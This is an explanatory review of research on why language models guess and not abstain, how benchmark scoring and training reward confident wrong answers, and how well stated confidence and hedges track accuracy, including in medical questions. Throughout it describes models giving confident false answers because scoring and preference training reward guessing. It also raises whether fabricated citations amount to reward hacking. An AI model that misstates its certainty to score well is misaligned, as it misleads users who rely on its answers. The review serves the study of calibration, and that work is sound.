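In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model what "PGGB" stands for. All three gave wrong answers instead of answering "I don't know". The answers were a statistical term, an investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Pretraining explains why models make false statements about rare facts, but developers train them further afterwards, partly to stop this. In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that the guessing persists because of how developers test their models.

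### The incentive argument

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine give "I don't know" essentially no credit, the same as a wrong answer. These nine include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert questions from dozens of fields). The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a 10-point scale. Its instructions suggest a score of 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, which would probably include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors.

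If wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, a guess can never score worse than an abstention and sometimes scores better, however unsure the model is. For example, if a birthday could be any of 365 days, a guess scores 1/365 of a point on average, while an abstention scores zero. The formal argument is that at least one of the possible answers must have some chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best choice.

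The next premise is that developers use these scores to choose between model versions, training methods and training data. The evidence for this is indirect. Google and OpenAI publish results on many of the same benchmarks when they release models, which shows that they pay attention to the scores but not how they make these choices.

If the premises hold, a developer choosing between two equally knowledgeable models will tend to pick the one that guesses more. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models always to give their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got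 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower score in the first test was therefore due to abstaining rather than knowing less.

### Error penalties and the threshold for guessing

Examiners can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with probability p of being right can expect this score from answering:

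p − (1 − p)L

Answering is worthwhile only if this is above zero, which means p(1 + L) > L. The threshold is therefore

t = L/(1 + L)

The table applies this to a model that is 60% sure of an answer.

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score from answering at 60% | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
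| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If t is 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

C. K. Chow analysed the same trade-off for automatic recognition systems in 1970. Kalai and colleagues add a proposal to state the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can't adapt to a penalty it isn't given. The right penalty depends on the harm an error could do, and they point out that a wrong acronym matters less than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. They acknowledge, however, that users rarely state a penalty. The doctor in Seoul, for example, would not normally tell a chatbot how much worse a wrong dose is than no answer.

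Penalties also work only as well as the model estimates its chance of being right. A model that is 80% sure but right 60% of the time will answer when the penalty L is 3, and lose 0.6 points per question on average. Even with a high penalty, a model can still give outdated information. If it is 95% sure that lorcaserin is still a recommended drug, it will say so when L is 9, because its confidence is above the 90% threshold.

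### An experiment with stated scoring rules

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule affects the case for adopting a simple remedy, a consistency check. They put the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the model gave the first answer. Otherwise it abstained.

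The table shows average scores without and with the remedy. A score of 1 would mean that every answer was right.

| Model | L = 0, rule not stated | L = 1, rule not stated | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
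| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Judging from the first two columns, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%. It also discarded some right answers, so accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. A developer would reject the check if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it if they deducted a point for each error.

When the question stated the rule, the remedy improved the scores at every penalty, including zero. Abstaining is pointless at a penalty of zero, so there the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. At a penalty of 1, the consistency check helped whether or not the question stated the rule. The penalty is therefore the main reason to adopt the check, and stating the rule lets the same model guess when guessing is harmless.

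At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the questions included the scoring rule. A model that always abstained would have scored higher. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

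Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as strong overconfidence, but the models in the experiment were never asked how confident they were. A model could have a sound estimate of its chances of being right and still fail to apply the rule.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found signs that models ignore their own stated confidence when deciding whether to answer, and that this confidence is itself poorly calibrated. The researchers told models the penalty for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100 points, and asked how confident they were. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is about 99% sure, yet the models still answered almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were mostly wrong. The researchers then used each model's stated confidence to apply the threshold themselves. At penalties of 10 or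 more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score on that test from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The model's stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the model had not used when deciding whether to answer. But the score was still below zero, which could not happen on average if the confidence were calibrated.

Small open models can respond to the wording of an abstention rule but not to its confidence threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. One model abstained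 on 483 of 500 questions at the 50% threshold, although about a third of its answers to those 483 would have been right. Frequent abstention therefore doesn't show that a model is weighing its chance of being right against the penalty for a wrong answer.

### Did leaderboards cause the guessing?

The experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows which scoring rules favour a remedy. It can't show that leaderboards made today's models guess, because the models were already finished and the researchers changed only the questions and the marking. A direct test would compare models selected by their developers under different scoring rules. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly criticises the analysis for naming both missing knowledge and incentives as contributors without separating their effects empirically. When OpenAI announced the research, it wrote that evaluations "do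 not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing.

Developers also don't choose models by accuracy alone. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that deducts a point for each error. Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, despite the leaderboards.

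The evidence is stronger when the scoring rule is part of the training itself. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned points. Only right answers earned a point, so "I don't know" scored zero, the same as a wrong answer. Typical benchmarks use the same rule, and no human preferences were involved in the scoring.

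The researchers then asked the models questions that had no answer, such as maths problems with a necessary number removed. Training had sharply reduced refusals in all four models, by more than 80% in some cases, and no trained model refused more than 16% of the questions in any of the three unanswerable sets. In another run, a tenth of the training problems were unanswerable, and the model earned the point on those only by answering "I don't know". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then refused 70% of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 1% after standard training, although all the training problems were about maths.

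This shows that a reward for correctness alone can teach a model not to abstain. But every problem in the standard training had a solution, so the models may have learned that questions always have answers, rather than that guessing is rewarded. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) avoids this problem by varying the reward. Across three small models, a reward for correctness alone produced the most overconfidence, and rewards that penalised misplaced confidence more heavily produced less.

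*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive argument. It argues that hallucination is built into the transformer, the type of neural network behind current LLMs, and that incentives affect only how it shows on the surface. It cites earlier work by the same researchers, in which hallucinations persisted without the incentives and stopped only when an external system checked the model's statements. The objection mainly concerns why false content arises, which Kalai and colleagues also trace to pretraining. It is weaker against their claim about abstention, because Shi and colleagues changed only the training, not the type of network, and three of their four models went from rarely declining unanswerable questions to declining most of them. The fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, still answered most.

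### Preference training and confident-sounding answers

Models may also guess because people like confident answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people or reward models give lower scores to answers that include "I'm not sure", the language model will learn to leave it out.

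Early evidence, including OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, showed that pretrained models generally gave well-calibrated probabilities for the next word and that further training made their calibration significantly worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises this evidence.

Recent reward models penalise expressions of doubt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the leader of a standard ranking, on the same answers phrased either directly or with an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher when it admits doubt, but all five scored it higher when it was phrased directly. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing between right and wrong answers also fell, by 22.6% on average.

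Fein and colleagues tested the reward models, not language models trained with them, so their results show the pressure but not its effect. Moon measured confidence before and after preference training in four open models. On multiple-choice questions, overconfidence rose in all four, by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Rescaling each model's probabilities with a single adjustment removed nearly all of the difference in calibration between the versions before and after training. The models' confidence also still distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

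Higher confidence also did not make these models worse at deciding when to answer. After preference training, their scores improved on a separate set of short factual questions with a stated threshold, but remained below zero. A model's confidence in its answers can therefore change separately from its willingness to abstain.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured how often Tülu 3, one of the same model families, gave confident wrong answers after each stage of training. These made up 0.28% of answers after pretraining and 1.16% after supervised training, in which the model imitates example answers. The rate rose to about 2.8% after preference training and 3.83% after a final stage that rewarded answers for passing automatic checks. Preference training added the most percentage points, but the rate had already quadrupled before it began, and it continued to rise when the model was rewarded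 for correctness instead of preferences.

The training method seems to affect calibration even when the examples are the same. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on one dataset using different methods. The model's expected calibration error was 0.034 after supervised training and 0.135 after reinforcement learning. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so supervised training repaired its calibration.

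### What the training text teaches about ignorance

Models may also guess because people rarely write "I don't know". Someone who doesn't know a drug's maximum dose usually doesn't publish a page about it, so questions in the training text mostly come with answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* mentions a similar explanation for why models state high confidence, which is that they imitate the way people express certainty.

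Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not be enough to stop models from guessing. The proof by Kalai and colleagues that pretraining produces errors holds even when the training data contains many abstentions. One reason is that an admission in the text reflects what its author didn't know. A biographer may write that a medieval bishop's birth date is unknown, and a model can learn to repeat that. But the biographer can't tell the model which dates in other books it has failed to learn. To abstain at the right times, a model needs some signal of what it knows.

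### Recognising a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) studied several models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many simpler patterns called features. They found features that indicate whether a model recognises a person or thing as one it can recall facts about.

In March 2025 researchers described internal features that affect when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, refuses to answer. Features that lead to a "can't answer" reply seem to be active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model didn't recognise the name and declined to answer. It answered basketball when they asked about Michael Jordan. When they artificially activated the familiar-name features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

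This mechanism can fail when a model has learned a name but not the fact being asked about. Asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some familiar-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. In the same way, a model might answer a specialist question about a drug's rare interaction because it recognises the drug, even if it has never learned the answer.

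The evidence for the mechanism is incomplete. The researchers needed unusually strong interventions to change the model's replies, and activating the features for unfamiliar names didn't make it decline the question about Jordan. Results from other models are mixed. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that changing a model's activations can suppress refusals as easily as it can induce them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) searched 32,768 features of a small model and found one that starts a refusal, but none that marks invented answers in general. That result would also fit a model that answers by default and refuses only when something triggers it, the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

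### Where the explanations predict different things

These explanations are partly compatible. Incentives and training data concern why a model learned to guess, while recognition concerns what happens inside the model when it receives a question. For example, the rewards a developer chooses could affect how easily a familiar name suppresses a refusal. But the explanations lead to different predictions in some cases.

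When questions announced a heavy penalty for wrong answers, the four models tested by Kalai and colleagues guessed somewhat less, and those tested by Wang and colleagues hardly changed. A model that guessed as a deliberate test-taking strategy should have stopped, so these results suggest that guessing is more a habit from training than a calculation about the test. The incentive argument could still hold, because developers can favour models that guess even if the models have no strategy. Announcing penalties to finished models may therefore achieve less than changing how developers train and select them.

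Shi and colleagues found that models trained only on correctness also tended not to abstain, so preference training is neither necessary for guessing nor likely to be its main cause. Human preferences may still explain much of the confident tone, since a reward for the right final answer does not depend on how confident the model sounds.

The incentive and recognition explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for famous and obscure subjects. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of giving the right maximum dose for either a famous drug or an obscure one. If it has learned that guessing always scores better than declining, it will answer both questions, but if it relies on recognition, it will answer only the one about the famous drug. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found both kinds of behaviour when it asked many models about names. Refusals were common for little-known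 names and almost absent for famous ones, as recognition would predict, but some models never refused and wrote a confident biography every time. The refusals could also come from models that estimate their own accuracy well, because models are usually less accurate about obscure people. To tell whether recognition or estimated accuracy causes the refusals, researchers would have to compare famous and obscure subjects on questions that a model is equally likely to get right.

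## How well a model's stated confidence predicts whether it is right

Michael and colleagues ran one of the broader tests of stated confidence and set their analysis plan in advance. They gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 six sets of questions. Two sets covered general knowledge and science, one contained logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, and one tested reading comprehension. In the fifth, the models judged ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately false. In the sixth, LifeEval, they estimated how long people live. For each multiple-choice question, a model gave a probability for every option, and the researchers took the highest as its confidence.

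The models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points overall. The gap varied widely between the sets. The models were overconfident about the logic puzzles, of which they solved only 58.6%, and about the ready-made answers. On the science and reading questions, where they did very well, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

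### The hard-easy effect

The six sets differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. The model is given a person's sex and the age they have reached. It guesses their age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability for any guess.

On the hardest level, where the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% but the true probability was 9.6%. On the easiest, where it could be off by up to 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 percentage points between the two levels, when it should have risen by 82 to match the true probability.

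Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that it is a statistical artefact, an idea Michael and colleagues trace to Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), among others. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will change too little as difficulty changes, even without a specific tendency towards overconfidence on hard questions.

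Errors in judging difficulty can alone make a model overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, even if it is perfectly calibrated overall. As an invented example, suppose a model faces equal numbers of easy and hard questions. It gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, but mistakes a quarter of each kind for the other. Of 100 questions that look easy to it, 75 are easy and 25 are hard, so it gets 75 right. Of 100 that look hard, it gets 45 right. If it states 75% confidence on questions that look easy and 45% on those that look hard, it is perfectly calibrated overall. But its average confidence is 52.5% on the hard questions, where its accuracy is 30%, and 67.5% on the easy ones, where its accuracy is 90%.

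This kind of noise cannot explain everything that Michael and colleagues found. The example model's confidence is right on average, whereas the real models' confidence was 9 points too high. The researchers acknowledge that part of the excess may come from choosing difficult tests, but they also point to cases where a model lacks relevant facts and has no sign that it lacks them. In LifeEval, the question also states how close the guess has to be, which should have helped the models judge the difficulty.

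### Hard questions in specialised fields

Even if the effect is an artefact, someone who asks mostly hard questions will get more wrong answers than the model's confidence implies.

Specialist questions are often hard for a model because they depend on rare facts or recent revisions. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested factual recall in nine models, most of them from 2024. GPT-4o answered 90% of TriviaQA questions correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07. On SimpleQA, which asks about more obscure facts, it got 35% right and its ECE was 0.45. In one case, a model was 93% sure that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known researchers in AI, had won the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, which actually went to Michio Sugeno.

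The format of the question matters almost as much. When Chhikara offered the correct answer alongside three wrong ones, GPT-4o's accuracy on SimpleQA rose to 73% and its ECE fell to 0.04. Many calibration studies use multiple-choice questions, but doctors and accountants normally type open questions, so a model that is well calibrated in those studies may be less well calibrated on the answers they receive.

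A model's calibration depends on how hard a question is for the model, not for people. A standard textbook question may defeat most adults but be easy for a model, which may then be underconfident. A question about a little-known national guideline can look just as simple, and its wording may not reveal that the guideline barely appeared in the model's training data. The difficulty of LifeEval's questions was always apparent, so its results may understate overconfidence about rare facts.

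### Newer models and weaker models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested more recent models with ConfidenceBench in July 2026. They wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private, so that no model could have seen them in training. A quarter tested spatial reasoning, a quarter exact arithmetic, and a quarter the recall of a particular word from a famous book. The rest were effectively unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

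The table gives some of the Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Who answered | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guesses at 25% confidence | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

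Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the most accurate model, answering 82.7% of questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, so its actual confidence figures helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in all four categories. Underconfidence leads users to do some unnecessary checking, but it is safer than overconfidence.

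Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, stated either about 25% or 80–100% confidence in nearly all its answers, and was severely overconfident about spatial questions and words from books. It was one of Google's newest models at the time, but scored worse than the models of the previous generation. Within each family and generation, the larger model scored better, but Brier scores also improve with accuracy, so this does not prove that a larger model's stated confidence better predicts whether it is right.

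The benchmark's questions about words in books are the only ones that resemble recalling an exact dose or section number. Several OpenAI and Google models refused many of these questions, mostly on copyright grounds, and the researchers counted each refusal as a guess at 25% confidence. The benchmark is therefore least informative about those models on the questions closest to specialist recall.

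Ghosh and Panday (2026) make a stronger claim in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, arguing that weaker models overestimate themselves most. The title refers to a psychological finding that the least competent people do the same. The researchers asked each of four models 6,000 questions from standard tests.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
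| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 80.9% | 18.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 75.4% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.9% | 70.9% | 27.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 95.7% | 23.3% | 72.4 |

The claim rests largely on Kimi K2, whose results look wrong. It scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, a four-option test where guessing would give about 25%. A fault in how the researchers read or marked its answers is a more likely cause than lack of knowledge. The marking may also have been too strict for other models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro got 60.3% on TriviaQA, while the older GPT-4o got 90% on Chhikara's sample of the same test. Without Kimi K2, there is no steady trend, because Haiku 4.5 was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but also less overconfident.

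Any such trend has a simpler explanation. If all models state about 97% confidence whatever the question, the less accurate ones will necessarily be more overconfident. This is the hard-easy effect again, with weaker models in place of harder questions.

### Better information than the stated figure

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that the probabilities large models assigned to multiple-choice options matched their accuracy reasonably well. They also had a model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true, using the probability of the reply "true" as a measure of confidence. Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied the confidence that models stated and found that it was often too high, though less so in more capable models. These results are now dated, but they raised the possibility that a model contains better information about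 its accuracy than its stated confidence conveys.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, from March 2026, examined stated confidence in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Miao and Ungar first had each model answer questions without mentioning confidence. They trained a probe on its activations to predict how often it would get each question right in 50 attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. They then had the model rate its confidence without answering, and trained a second probe to predict that rating.

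The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite.

The researchers also changed the activations directly. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations along its confidence direction raised its average stated confidence on maths questions from 45% to 86%, and shifting them the opposite way lowered it to 18%. They then measured the accuracy signal for each question and adjusted the stated confidence to match, which cut calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

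Even if the probe only detected hard questions, its signal would be useful, because a confidence figure that reflects a question's difficulty is better than one that doesn't. It is less certain whether the result holds for leading models.

Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities in GPT-4o and two Llama models, and found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. But the models had already reached an answer in their written reasoning, which makes the final answer token very probable whether or not the reasoning is sound.

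Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, compared stated confidence with other self-ratings as predictors of error. They gave 12 models 38 tasks, from coding to moral judgement. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, its ability, the effort required and four other qualities on a scale from 1 to 10. In most models, effort or ability predicted errors better than confidence did. Using each model's most predictive rating raised AUROC by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points over confidence alone. Some of this gain comes from choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results.

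The ratings also affected decisions about when to answer. On hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything. When it could abstain, 35.2% of its answers were right if it first considered its confidence, and 39.4% if it considered effort instead. Gemini 3 Flash hardly improved, from 52.4% when it had to answer to at most 53.2% when it could abstain.

Effort was the best predictor of whether an answer was right on tasks that needed reasoning, but this advantage largely disappears for specialist facts. On tasks that needed recall, confidence and ability were more often the best predictors. This makes sense, because a model can recall a wrong dose with as little effort as the right one.

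### Have reasoning models solved the problem?

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, did far better than ordinary chat models on LifeEval.

| Average on LifeEval | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Increase in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
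| Confidence figures that were multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The reasoning models and the chat models guessed ages almost equally well, so the difference lies in their confidence. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. In the fourth row, a value of 1 would mean that confidence did not change with difficulty, and Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996.

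On these figures, reasoning models have nearly solved the problem, but reasoning may not be the only cause, because most of the chat models were older or smaller. Michael and colleagues also told the chat models to reason step by step. ConfidenceBench offers a cleaner comparison because it tested GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning effort. The model's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, with no further gain at high effort.

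Other studies found that reasoning helped little or even did harm. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026), all the models tested remained overconfident when they reasoned. Suppressing certain phrases that contributed to overconfidence improved calibration more than letting the models reason normally. Miao and Ungar found that the directions for accuracy and confidence were weakly aligned when a model only rated its confidence (cosine similarity of up to 0.26), but largely opposed when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in one reply (−0.63). They tested small models without the long training in reasoning that newer models receive, so this finding may not apply to those.

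Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the disagreement between studies most clearly. It had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the 11 models on LifeEval, at 0.025. In Ghosh and Panday's tests, also with reasoning on, its confidence averaged 99.5% and had almost no correlation with whether its answers were right (0.01). Marking errors could explain some of the weak correlation, but not why the model stated near-certainty on almost every question.

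The difference between the tasks probably explains the contrast. On LifeEval, a model can estimate its chance of being right from what it knows about how lifespans vary. When it has to recall who won an award or what a statute's filing deadline is, it may have nothing to reason from, and a longer chain of reasoning can end in the same wrong answer. Difficulty also seems to limit how well confidence matches accuracy. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that the match was better in larger models on standard tasks, but remained poor on hard tasks even in the largest.

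Developers can train models to state their confidence more accurately. However, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning can only reward confidence figures the model actually produces, so a model that nearly always states the same high confidence has little chance to learn when a lower figure would be better. The paper proposes first training the model on examples to widen the range of figures it states, and only then rewarding accurate confidence.

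Reasoning has thus made stated confidence more accurate where a model can estimate its own chances of being right, but the evidence does not show the same improvement for obscure facts. Among these calibration tests, ConfidenceBench covers the most recent models, but it predates GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1.

### Do hedges match accuracy?

Most chatbot users never ask the model for a percentage, so they can only judge its confidence from its wording. A hedge such as "probably" can mislead them if the model uses the word in an unusual sense, chooses a word that doesn't match its probability estimate, or has the wrong estimate.

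Models interpret expressions of likelihood much as people do, so unusual meanings are a minor problem. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn 11 such expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, then compared the results with a summary of 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people and gave similar numbers, though mostly a little higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. People disagree about this word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50.

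Language models can be unreliable at putting a known probability into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts, each made up of 100 probability estimates for an event such as a flood or a severe allergic reaction to a drug. The models chose from seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same forecast again, but they did not reliably choose a stronger phrase when the probability was higher. They did even worse when describing how certain the forecast itself was. Giving them the key figures for each forecast, so they didn't have to calculate them, did not fix the problem. Seven of the nine were open models, mostly small, but the set also included GPT-5.4.

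In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions and express their certainty in words. For each phrase, they calculated the probability that best fitted whether the answers containing it were right. The table compares these probabilities for GPT-4o on science questions with how people read the same phrases.

| Phrase | People's reading | Best fit to GPT-4o's accuracy |
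|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |

A reader who took "very likely" at face value would therefore have trusted those answers far too much, while "I think" deserved slightly more trust than people give it. The individual figures are unreliable, however. The 0% for "likely" is hard to believe and probably reflects a handful of answers, since the researchers fitted the values on only 300 questions from each set.

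When Duan and colleagues scored hedges by their ordinary human meaning, the scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, where AUROC was 0.41, so its wrong answers tended to have the more confident wording. Fitting the hedge scores to the model raised AUROC to about 0.6. Hedges contain some information about accuracy, but a reader would need a separate set of scores for each model to make full use of it.

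### How readers judge a model's answers

Even well-chosen hedges help only if readers respond to them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* with 301 people in the United States, most of whom had no special knowledge of the topics. Participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

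Readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones using the models' usual explanations. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59–0.60, compared with 0.75–0.78 for the models' own token probabilities, so the explanations left out much of the information in those probabilities. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers' estimates were lowest when an answer began with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". Readers also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them spot errors. This is especially dangerous in specialised fields, where a wrong answer can come with several paragraphs of plausible detail.

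To test whether hedges that reflect the model's confidence help readers, Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the hedge happened to match the model's token probability. Readers then estimated more accurately how likely an answer was to be right, and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The multiple-choice participants also had to answer the questions themselves, and the matching hedges made no difference to their accuracy. They could recognise doubtful answers more often but did not know enough to correct them.

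## Confidence and error in medical, legal and financial answers

Doctors, lawyers and accountants need to know whether a model's confidence is as reliable in their field as it is elsewhere. Models tend to be most overconfident on hard questions in any field, and professional examinations are hard, so overconfidence on a medical or legal test doesn't show that the field itself is the cause. To isolate the effect of the field, researchers would have to compare a model's confidence on medical and non-medical questions that it answers equally accurately. The main studies did not do this, but some of their results are still relevant.

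### Stated confidence on medical licensing questions

Omar (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 models on 655 questions from 2023 licensing examinations. The questions covered internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, paediatrics and general surgery, and each appeared in three wordings. For every question, the model divided 100% confidence among the four options. All the models date from before 2025, so the results don't describe current models, but few later studies report stated confidence in medicine in such detail.

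On average, the models stated 76.1% confidence when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

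In the paper's table, Llama-3-70B had the largest gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, at 5.9 percentage points, although the paper's text lists GPT-4o as having the largest, at 5.4. Even these gaps are too small to be useful to a doctor. GPT-4o's confidence had a standard deviation of 14–16 points among both its right and its wrong answers, so the two groups largely overlapped.

The weaker models were badly overconfident, GPT-3.5 by 33 points, but the better ones were not. GPT-4o was underconfident, with 73.8% of its answers correct and an average confidence of 63%. Its confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right, and lowering it on every question would not have helped anyone find the mistakes.

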